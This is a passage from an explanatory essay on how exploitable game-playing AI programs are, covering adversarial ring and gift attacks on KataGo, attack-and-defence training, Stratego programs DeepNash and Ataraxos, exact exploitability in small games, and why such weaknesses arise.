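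Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued with newer networks. They called one adversary "continuous" because they kept switching its opponent to the latest KataGo network during training, and another "big" because it builds larger rings. The table also includes a "gift" adversary, which doesn't use rings. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary with the compute used to train the KataGo network it faced.

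| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring practice | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
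| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The original adversary's share is 10% here, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's training compute higher than Wang and colleagues did.

The 47% result gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, but it matters because the adversary won its games with a trick that any amateur could have stopped. The big adversary's results show that the May 2024 network's exploitability was at least 0.5 at 4,096 visits and at least 0.12 at 65,536.

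In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, lost all 200 of its test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, producing the big adversary.

The big adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary had won 27%, despite training much longer against networks from that period, so the earlier result had understated the network's vulnerability.

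### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained the gift adversary from an early copy of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings, so that training would be more likely to find other strategies. The gift adversary learned to exploit the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position.

The attack works when KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own in a place where the adversary can capture both. Capturing one stone in return would restore the position from before KataGo added its stone, so the superko rule forbids it. The adversary can then use its next move to save a group that should have died. KataGo would gain nothing from giving up the two stones even without the superko rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

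The team's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a typical game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this did no harm, and kept doing so. At move 344, the same kind of gift revived a large group, and another at move 366 decided the game.

This attack is much less effective when KataGo searches deeply. Pelrine reproduced it against the December 2023 network when it played without search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He could set up the right positions, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. The weakness probably predates that network, since Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged such positions.

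### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add practice positions only for attacks somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by training an adversary and a defender in turn. They began with the original adversary and the KataGo network it had beaten. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender.

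The defender learned only from its own moves in games against the adversary, so those games supplied about 10% of its training data. In preliminary experiments, raising this share to at least 20% often made the defender much weaker at ordinary Go.

With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with. The defenders continued to beat adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because the training data still included games against them. But they rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries played poorly apart from their one trick.

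The ninth adversary, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It still used a ring, but around a small diamond of four stones, while earlier adversaries had surrounded larger groups or groups with more complicated fights. A person who can stop one version can almost certainly stop them all, but the defenders had to learn new variations separately.

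Finding attacks also took a lot of computation. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days for the nine rounds of defence. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversaries did badly when the defender used as few as 16 visits. The ninth adversary beat all the defenders, including those from these three rounds, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck on weak versions of the attack.

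They also trained two adversaries that had never faced any of the intermediate defenders. One is the atari adversary, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while encouraging the defender to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the player can connect on the other.

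Once the atari adversary has surrounded the ring, it threatens to split one of these joints. The defender fills the gap to stay connected, but this uses up a liberty that the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The defender could have saved it by capturing some of the adversary's stones that were in atari instead.

This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096, using less than 5% of the compute that went into the defender. The other new adversary also used a ring, but passed for its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training*, another of the team's web pages, reports that this second adversary's win rate fell from 91.5% to 5% over the same increase in visits. This attack depended partly on a default setting that prevented the defender from passing in reply and winning immediately on White's compensation points. Changing that setting would stop this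 version of the attack, though Tseng and colleagues expect further training would have found another.

The training also seems to have made the program worse at ordinary Go. The 2022 KataGo network won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. This result alone means the defender's exploitability is at least 0.32, higher than the minimum of 0.18 found with the ninth adversary at the same setting.

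### A program with a different kind of network

The Go programs that had lost to the ring attack all used convolutional networks, although two have no public code and only probably did. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information can take many layers to travel around a large group. Wu had suggested that these networks might learn a local way of judging whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups.

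To test whether this design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets each layer combine information from patches anywhere on the board. The program had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days using a method similar to KataGo's. It learned only from self-play, with no practice against rings.

According to *Vision transformer*, the team's page on this experiment, the program's estimated rating was 3,877 at 32,768 visits, about the level of the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits, it beat the professional Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li, another professional. Li won the first game after an opening pattern that had troubled other Go programs, and agreed to avoid it in the second.

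The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer program, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.56. Pelrine also beat the program with a ring at 65,536 visits.

The experiment is good evidence that convolutional networks are not the underlying cause of the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. It is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs. The program had received under 3% as much training as the 2022 KataGo network, and the adversary's total training, including its earlier training against KataGo, took nearly five times as much compute as the program's.

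Tseng and colleagues also mention another team's network, which combined convolutional and transformer layers. It was more reliable on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but it still evaluated some of the positions incorrectly.

### How much harder the attacks became

KataGo's practice positions helped somewhat. The original adversary won 72% of games against the undefended network even at ten million visits, while the big adversary won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary built nearly the same shape inside every ring, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer versions of the attack still worked.

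The December 2023 network was also harder for a person to beat. Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against an undefended KataGo bot, but with the continuous adversary's method he failed more than 20 times before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The big adversary's method was easier to copy, and he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts.

Training the original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days in total, compared with 4,476 for the continuous adversary and 3,671 for the big adversary. But KataGo's own training compute had nearly doubled between the 2022 and May 2024 networks, so the compute needed for a successful attack, relative to KataGo's training, had barely changed.

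More search helped most against the gift and atari attacks. For comparison with an ordinary opponent, Tseng and colleagues played two copies of a program against each other, kept one at a fixed number of visits, and measured how quickly the other's win rate rose as its visits increased. The programs needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies.

The defended program may still have been vulnerable at 4,096 visits, even though the atari adversary failed there. The ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits after training only against defenders using at most 512 visits. Training can also seem to stall before a breakthrough. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

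Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard based on human ability. Suppose an observer who knows where a program will go wrong could let a person of ordinary skill choose certain moves for it, without telling that person what will happen next. The program fails the standard if the person's moves would consistently turn its losses into wins. All the defended programs failed, since an amateur could nearly always stop these attacks, for example by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

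### Proposals for a better defence

Wu gave a similar assessment in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still called the problem "unsolved" as a matter of fundamental research. Rings can differ in size, number of liberties and how they interact with other groups, and he expects KataGo to misjudge some combinations however many examples he adds. He said that people can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

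Tseng and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful that a large enough collection of attacks could lead to a full defence, because the programs needed little compute to learn to stop each known attack. Most of the compute in their nine rounds went into finding attacks, so they suggest developing faster ways to find varied ones. Finding attacks faster would help only if the defending programs eventually began to generalise between variations, which they did not do reliably in the nine rounds.

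Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of strategies or aim more directly at an equilibrium. These methods might discover rings and learn to defend them without being given the positions. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting a program keep learning while others attack it, so that a trick that worked once might not keep working.

### KataGo in 2026

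KataGo has since moved to transformers itself. Its release notes from May 2026 describe experimental tools for training them, though the playing software could not yet use the resulting networks. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version to support transformers. According to the KataGo training site, the first transformer joined the main training run on 25 August, and a transformer is now the highest-rated network there. On 15 September, the developers wrote that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back.

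The KataGo site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. These games include a variety of networks to reduce the effect of rock-paper-scissors patterns, but they don't test the networks against programs trained to exploit them. The site's news log doesn't mention ring attacks. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, warns that one strong network released in 2025 might lack later fixes for blind spots, so work on such fixes was continuing that year.

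A limited search found no published test of the cyclic attack on KataGo's 2026 transformers. The tests by Tseng and colleagues did not cover the strongest networks available in 2024, because KataGo had begun releasing a larger type that their modified software could not run. Their own transformer lost to the attack 78% of the time, which is a reason to suspect that KataGo's transformers share the weakness. But it had much less training and no practice with rings, so its loss rate is a poor guide to how often KataGo's transformers would lose.

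## Stratego and small benchmark games: self-play designed to approach equilibrium

Tseng and colleagues suggested replacing ordinary self-play with methods designed to approach an equilibrium more directly. Researchers had already built such methods for games with hidden information, where players have to randomise and ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies without converging. DeepMind's league for AlphaStar reduced this cycling by adding opponents. DeepNash, the company's 2022 program for the board game Stratego, instead changes the learning rule so that the program converges while playing only itself.

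In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks on a ten-by-ten board, and they then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an opposing piece, the players reveal both, and the higher rank usually captures the lower. Capturing the opponent's flag wins the game. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, while a hold'em player can be dealt only 1,326 different hands. Poker programs that re-solve during play keep track of every hand a player might hold, but a program can't keep track of every possible Stratego arrangement.

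### How DeepNash learns

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One wins a point if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time, but two learners can keep circling this equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, stop the circling with a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD). It starts from a reference policy, which can be any policy that gives every action some chance, and changes each player's reward to

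reward − η·log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + η·log(π′(b)/ρ′(b))

Here π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, and ρ(a) is the probability that the reference policy chooses it. π′ and ρ′ are the same probabilities for the opponent's action b, and η sets the strength of the penalty. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does and gains reward when the opponent does so, which keeps the game zero-sum.

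The players then learn in this altered game. The penalty pulls them back toward the reference policy, so their strategies move in smaller and smaller circles until they settle at a single point. This point is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, because the penalty distorts the result. The algorithm makes this point the new reference policy and starts again.

Suppose η is 0.2 and the first reference policy has both players choosing heads 99.9% of the time. Play settles with the matching player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the other player 26.3%. Using those figures as the new reference gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%. A larger η makes play settle faster in each round, but closer to the old reference, so the algorithm may need more rounds.

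Repeating these steps provably leads to an equilibrium if play settles completely each time. DeepNash's neural network only approximates this process. It trained for 7.2 million learning steps of 768 self-play games each, or about 5.5 billion games, and moved gradually from one reference policy to the next.

The network also gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones. If the blunders available on each turn had a combined probability of 0.1%, an opponent who made harmless moves for 500 turns would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Perolat and colleagues recognised that a patient opponent could profit by waiting for a blunder. They trained DeepNash further with a version of the policy that drops moves below a 3% threshold and rounds the remaining probabilities, and they filtered out other obvious mistakes during play. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion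 and co-author, also looked for weaknesses in successive versions so that the team could fix them.

### DeepNash's matches

DeepNash played 50 ranked games on the Gravon server over two weeks in April 2022 and won 42, placing third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. Most of its few losses to one of these, Celsius1.1, came when that program captured pieces early with a high-ranking piece, a risky plan that usually failed. An equilibrium strategy in a game with hidden information can still lose individual games to a lucky gamble, so these losses do not necessarily reflect errors by DeepNash.

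Perolat and colleagues conclude that DeepNash converged to an approximate equilibrium in Stratego. The match results do not establish this, because none of the opponents was a program trained to beat DeepNash. The team considered estimating a best response during training computationally intractable. That is a good reason not to use exploitability as a training objective, but it does not rule out training one adversary against the finished program, as Timbers and colleagues did in Go with approximate best response.

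The Gravon test had much the same flaw as AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to repeat anything that worked. Sokota and colleagues add that most players had left Gravon by then, and that its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. They built a rival program and so may be biased, but a ranking of 25 people is hard to reconcile with a test against the best players.

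In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. This suggests that doubts about the level of its earlier opponents were justified. The players who beat it may simply have been stronger, and the score does not show whether any of them had found a weakness that others could exploit.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues trained their own Stratego program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000. They estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos needed 163 million self-play games, about a thirtieth of DeepNash's total.

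Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Each training update raises the probability of moves that did better than expected, but penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy and for changing too much at once. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos keeps the same reference throughout. For moves, the reference picks a random movable piece and then one of its legal moves at random. Over some 42,000 rounds of training, the weight of the penalty for straying from the reference shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the updates become smaller too.

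The program remained weak if the penalty shrank too slowly. When the penalty shrank too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable, which often made it easy to exploit and left it little capacity to learn more.

During a match, Ataraxos also searches before each move. A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. The program samples possible sets of hidden pieces and plays out each candidate move for 40 turns, with its own network moving for both sides. It then uses the results to make one more small update to its policy.

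This search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, which could make the program too specialised. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search's choices close to the original network's, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had without any search. They attribute the drop to the search exploiting quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

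The main test of Ataraxos was a series of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world and 15 Dutch championships. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and the games took place over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. It then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

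This was a much better test of a fixed policy than DeepNash's games on Gravon, because one of the best players in the world had the time and a reason to look for a weakness. But Niemeijer had to find it by playing, and 20 games gave him few chances to discover a plan and then repeat it. Ataraxos also arranged its pieces differently in every game, so Niemeijer could not replay an earlier game move for move.

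Ataraxos also played Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per side, which gave its opponents more practice against it. Sokota and colleagues first tested the network without search in three 50-game series. It beat the players ranked third and fourth in the world by 36–12 and 29–17, with the remaining games drawn, but beat Niemeijer, who was ranked first, by only 26–21. He then lost 31–14 over 50 games against the version with search, even though it arranged its pieces in the same way as the version he had already played, so his experience did not offset the benefit of search. How well he would have done with another 50 games against the same version is unknown.

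None of these opponents was a program trained to beat Ataraxos, and Ataraxos outscored the people it played. The matches therefore give no useful lower bound on its exploitability.

### Exact exploitability in five smaller games

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measured exactly how exploitable programs trained with similar methods were. It used five games that are small enough for a best response calculation but much larger than the usual test games. A player can face between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations in each game, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

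One game is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game about connecting opposite edges of a board. Both are played on nine cells, and neither player can see the other's moves. In one version of each game, a player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose again, and in the other the player loses the turn.

The best-response calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Rudolph and colleagues used it to compare seven training methods. For every combination of game and method, they tried 50 settings with three runs each, then ran the best five settings ten more times each. In total, they did 7,000 runs of ten million steps each.

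Three of the methods, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), are generic policy-gradient methods. They play games with the current policy and make the more successful actions more likely. The others came from researchers who thought hidden information required more specialised methods.

| Approach | Method tested | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Generic policy gradient | PPO, PPG, MMD | Lowest overall, with little difference among the three |
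| Moving reference policy, as in DeepNash | R-NaD | Close to the generic methods in some cases, usually higher |
| Fictitious play | Heinrich and Silver's method | Close to the generic methods in some cases, usually higher |
| Best responses to a mixture of earlier policies | PSRO | Much higher in most games |
| Counterfactual regret minimization with neural networks | ESCHER | Much higher in all five games |

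The maximum exploitability on this scale is 1. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across settings was between 0.99 and 1, and at the best tenth of settings it was between 0.72 and 0.80. A separate check estimated exploitability instead of calculating it exactly. In that check, MMD scored about 0.14 in tic-tac-toe with hidden moves and 0.20 in the version of Hex where a player loses a turn after a failed attempt. If there are no draws and the players swap seats, 0.20 means an opponent can win 60% of games.

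The generic methods did well only with enough regularisation, which came from a bonus for keeping choices random. This bonus works much like a penalty for departing from a random reference policy. On average, exploitability was lowest when the bonus's weight was between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries default to a weight between 0 and 0.01, which may help explain why earlier researchers found that generic methods performed badly.

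Rudolph and colleagues expected the generic methods to win, and one of the researchers, Samuel Sokota, had helped develop MMD and later co-wrote the Ataraxos paper. They reduced the risk of bias by trying the same number of settings for each method and publishing their code. They warn that four of the five games are fairly similar, that they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and that longer training might have changed the order. The results are good evidence that a specialised method is not always necessary, but weaker evidence that R-NaD is worse in a game as large as Stratego.

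The best programs were still far from equilibrium. A variant of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) that stores a strategy for every situation reached exploitability of 0.0004 and 0.0010 in the two games where MMD scored 0.14 and 0.20. Fictitious play with exact best responses did much worse than this CFR variant. Its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of the board games after 512 rounds, consistent with the earlier results on how slowly it can converge.

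### Later measurements and match results

Later papers still use exact calculations for small games. *NashDreamer* (2026) presents a training method in which a program learns a model of the game, but it measures exploitability in the true game rather than in the model. For tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, it uses the software that Rudolph and colleagues released.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) instead reports training adversaries against Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a reduced three-player version, the adversaries won about 1.0 units per round from a copy of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 from copies trained for longer. The drop is encouraging, although a better adversary might have won more. With three players, even an equilibrium strategy would not guarantee that Solly breaks even on average.

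For larger games, match results are easier to obtain. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game, trained with a plain policy-gradient method for seven days on four graphics cards. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The longer series is a substantial test by the standards of human matches, but it does not set an upper bound on exploitability.

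### From small games to Stratego

The exact results are a decent reason to expect Ataraxos to be less exploitable than a program trained by ordinary self-play. Its updates combine the same elements as the generic methods that did best, and those methods reduced exploitability itself as well as losses in matches.

Results from the small games are a poor basis for estimating how exploitable Ataraxos is. A run of ten million steps is long enough to visit a fair share of the situations in those games. Ataraxos trained for 208 billion steps, but each Stratego player can set up the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. Stratego games also often last hundreds of moves, which gives small errors more chances to add up. Since generic methods can leave an exploitability of 0.14 even in a form of tic-tac-toe, it isn't safe to assume that exploitability is near zero in Stratego.

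In the small games, the less exploitable methods generally also did better in matches against the others. This partly supports using match results when exploitability can't be measured exactly. However, all those programs were trained to play well in general, and none was trained to beat one particular opponent, as the adversary that beat KataGo was.

A trained adversary would be a useful intermediate test. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, but the code for Ataraxos is public and training a copy is affordable. With search, Ataraxos takes about 1.26 seconds per move on a high-end graphics card, compared with 0.004 seconds without it. An adversary would therefore probably have to do most of its training against the network alone and then play the full program, much as KataGo's adversaries trained mostly against weaker settings.

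## Whether the exploits come from unvisited positions or from approximation error

OpenAI's 2017 Dota 2 bot had never faced an early magic wand in training, so it lost to a player who bought one early. Few exploits have such a simple cause. After AlphaGo mishandled Lee Sedol's move 78, its developers left open whether it had seen too few similar positions or had not searched deeply enough. The ring attack on KataGo is even harder to explain, because KataGo kept misjudging rings after its training included them.

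### Three explanations

A program may play badly in a position because nothing like it came up in training. It may also have trained on similar positions and still misjudge them through approximation error, either because its network learned a rule that fails there or because its abstraction treats different situations as the same. Or self-play may have settled into a pattern in which neither copy tests the weakness. An attacking copy that shares the defender's misjudgement won't try the winning plan, so the defender never loses because of its mistake.

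Each explanation suggests a different repair: more varied positions, a better network or abstraction, or a different training opponent. But the causes are hard to tell apart because one can lead to another. A network evaluates an unfamiliar position by generalising from familiar ones, so an error there is also a failure to generalise. If the attacking copy then avoids the position because of that error, the position stays unfamiliar and the error goes uncorrected. It is therefore more useful to ask which cause, if removed while the others remain, would make the weakness disappear.

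### A mistake that costs almost nothing in training

Suppose a program plays perfectly except after one odd move, when it makes an error and loses 1 point. All its other games are ties. If the odd move occurs in one self-play game in 10,000, the error costs the program an average of

1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001 points per game.

An outsider can play the odd move every time and win 1 point per game, so the program's exploitability is 1. If the move were ten times rarer in self-play, the average training loss would fall to 0.00001, but exploitability would still be 1.

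Training adjusts a network to do well on average in its own games, so a program can visit a position thousands of times and still handle it badly. In KataGo's 57 million self-play games, a move that occurs once in 10,000 games would come up about 5,700 times. If a win is worth one point, correcting an error involving that move would gain at most 0.0001 points per game. If the correction took up capacity the network needed elsewhere and made its ordinary play worse by 0.0002 points per game, training would favour keeping the error.

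Traps that take several odd moves are much rarer. If a trap requires five particular moves and a copy plays each with a probability of 1%, the sequence has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. It would probably not occur in 57 million games.

In the usual argument for self-play, a copy that wins with the odd move repeats it until the defender learns. But this can fail if the move works only with the right follow-up. Suppose the copy finds the follow-up once in 100 attempts and wins 1 point, and otherwise loses 0.1 points for having wasted a move. Its average result from trying the odd move is

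0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.089 points.

Training will discourage the move, even though an opponent who knows the follow-up wins 1 point with it every time. Nothing in training pushes either copy to change, so the weakness can survive any number of further games.

In a game like Go, an equilibrium strategy must secure at least the game value from every position an opponent can reach against it, including through moves no sensible player would choose. It may make mistakes in positions it would never allow. In self-play, a program's copy leads it into only a small fraction of the positions that other opponents can reach.

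### Separating the causes in poker

Poker bots that solve an abstraction, a simplified version of the game, allow a cleaner test than Go programs because researchers know what the abstraction leaves out. A bot that groups hands together has trained on all of them but must play some different hands identically, which is approximation error. If the abstraction omits a bet size, the bot has never faced that bet in training, so the positions after it are unvisited.

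Lisý and Bowling separated the two causes by changing which bets local best response, their test program that looks one action ahead, could make. In one setting it used only the bet sizes in the bot's own abstraction, so play never left the game the bot had solved. In another it could choose from 56 sizes, including some outside the abstraction. The table gives the bots' losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). The figure of 90 comes from a full best response, because local best response lost to Full Cards when it used only bet sizes in the abstraction.

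| Bot | Merged cards? | Loss to familiar bets | Loss with 56 bet sizes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | Yes | 4,743 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | Yes | 4,789 | 4,675 |
| Full Cards | No | 90 | 2,403 |

Hyperborean 2014 lost about as much to familiar bets alone as to all 56 sizes. The difference of 114 mBB/h is well within sampling error, so unfamiliar bets cannot explain its loss to the familiar ones. Unfinished training is also an unlikely cause, since Lisý and Bowling note that competition bots of the time had generally converged well inside their abstractions. The remaining explanation is the merged cards. For Hyperborean 2013, the extra bet sizes added 319 mBB/h to the loss, only about 6% of the total.

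Full Cards merged no cards, but it had trained only against pot-sized and all-in bets, which left it vulnerable to other bet sizes. Four unfamiliar sizes were enough to cause most of its losses. A responder using the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in bets won 1,849 mBB/h.

Either simplification is therefore enough to make a bot lose far more than it would by folding every hand. A bot that uses both does not simply lose the sum of the two amounts. Hyperborean 2014's results do not prove that it handled unfamiliar bets well, because a responder already winning 4,789 with familiar bets may have gained little from others. If its cards had not been merged, the bot might still have been as vulnerable to new bet sizes as Full Cards was.

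Missing experience and approximation error also interacted in Full Cards. Its losses depended partly on how it translated new bets into familiar ones, and a less predictable translation method reduced the losses somewhat. A much better method might have protected it without further training.

The training opponent may explain part of the exploitability that Lisý and Bowling attribute to merging cards. In Johanson's limit poker experiments, training against a copy that merged the same hands accounted for between 70% and 79% of the learner's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling did not run this comparison in no-limit poker, so nobody knows how much of their figure of 4,789 comes from each cause. Merging cards made the weakness possible, but a better training opponent might have removed much of it even with the same cards merged.

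### Older weaknesses in Go and their repairs

Nobody can list the kinds of position a Go program has effectively learned from, but Go programs had several known weaknesses before the ring attack, and the repairs that worked offer some clues. Wang and colleagues describe them, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu, KataGo's creator.

Go programs of several designs misjudge ladders, the capturing sequences that run diagonally across the board, sometimes even with thousands of visits per move. Each side has only one useful move at every step, but the result depends on stones far away. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by writing a separate routine that works out ladders and gives the result to the network as an input. This suggests approximation error, since ladders are a basic tactic and the network needed help with the calculation. The evidence is not conclusive, because strong players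 seldom play a ladder out, and self-play may contain few complete examples.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) supports that reading. It describes networks that combine convolutional and transformer layers. To find out what the networks had learned about ladders, the researchers added an output that predicts whether the threatened stones can escape, and tested it on 166,500 ladder positions. The transformer layers made the predictions significantly better, so the network's design seems to matter for this error.

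A different repair worked for some complicated openings, such as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, in which a player needs several unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. Wu added many variations of these openings to KataGo's training. The repair required no new network design or special input, which suggests that the network had lacked experience of the right moves.

Wang and colleagues also built an artificial position that Black can always win. Whenever White tries to separate two black groups, Black connects them, and eventually Black captures a large group of white stones. People find this easy, but KataGo, playing both sides, loses as Black 40% of the time. The position is very different from those in real games, so KataGo has presumably never trained on it. The copy playing White punishes Black's mistake, so self-play from this position would produce many losses to learn from. Lack of experience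 therefore explains the losses better than a settled pattern of play between the copies, although the researchers suspect that the long sequence of exact replies also makes the position difficult.

### Wu's account of group life

Wu attributes the ring attack to both approximation error and a shortage of examples. He believes that Go networks learn a wrong rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and he described a simplified version of it, posting as lightvector, in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. Under this rule, the network starts anywhere on the group, follows it in every direction, and counts liberties and enclosed points until the group ends. If the total is high enough, it treats the group as safe. On a large ring, it never reaches an end, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and treats a group in serious danger as safe.

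In the online discussion *there are probably no superhuman go ais strong human players*, Wu explained why a convolutional network might learn such a rule. In each layer, a point receives information only from its neighbours, so a count of liberties has to travel along the group one stone at a time. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. The total is correct if the group branches but never loops, because each liberty then reaches a given stone by only one route, but in a ring the counts can keep circulating.

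To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu compares the problem to a common programming mistake, writing a routine that searches a graph without recording where it has been, which works only if the graph has no loops. The correct rule uses more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn.

Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited positions so that the surrounding group no longer formed a complete ring, KataGo stopped misjudging them, even though the stones inside were still surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring, which is a good answer to another participant, who doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which had trained separately from KataGo. All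 three badly misjudged rings, so an accident in KataGo's own training is an unlikely cause.

Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. For KataGo, that would be fewer than 57,000 of its 57 million games, possibly far fewer. The simple rule is right in more than 99.9% of cases, so learning a better one brings little benefit. If he is right, KataGo had visited rings, but too rarely to learn the harder rule. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation but acknowledged that he had no direct confirmation.

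One result suggests that the weakness is somewhat broader than his rule. Partway through training, Wang and colleagues' adversary was beating KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups with few liberties, and most of those groups were not rings. KataGo's network evidently misjudges large groups other than rings. The later ring attack worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits, but this earlier attack almost never did.

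### Activations inside the network

Wang and colleagues then looked for signs of the error inside KataGo's network. They took positions with a complete ring and broke the ring with the smallest change they could, such as swapping the colour of one stone or moving a stone one space. The changes hardly affected the score, the safety of the groups or the best next moves. The team compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for the two versions of each position.

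The clearest difference was in layer 26. Each layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. Breaking the ring changed the activations across the whole board in two or three of these channels. The same channels stood out in a simple constructed position and in positions based on real games. The effect was weaker when the ring was safe anyway. As a check, the researchers made a similar small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and the unusual difference disappeared.

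They also compared nine successive versions of KataGo, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. All nine were similar up to about layer 11. The last two diverged clearly from the others around layer 21. At layer 26, the newest version differed most from the undefended network in the same channels that had responded to breaking the ring.

These results are good evidence that the network reacts to the ring itself, as Wu's account predicts, and that training on rings changes this reaction. They do not establish that the channels count liberties. Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not be the root cause, since differences between the versions begin in earlier layers. They compared activations but did not test whether altering the channels would make KataGo judge rings correctly. Activations also cannot show why the network learned the wrong rule, because too few examples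 or too little capacity could produce the same activations.

### After KataGo trained on rings

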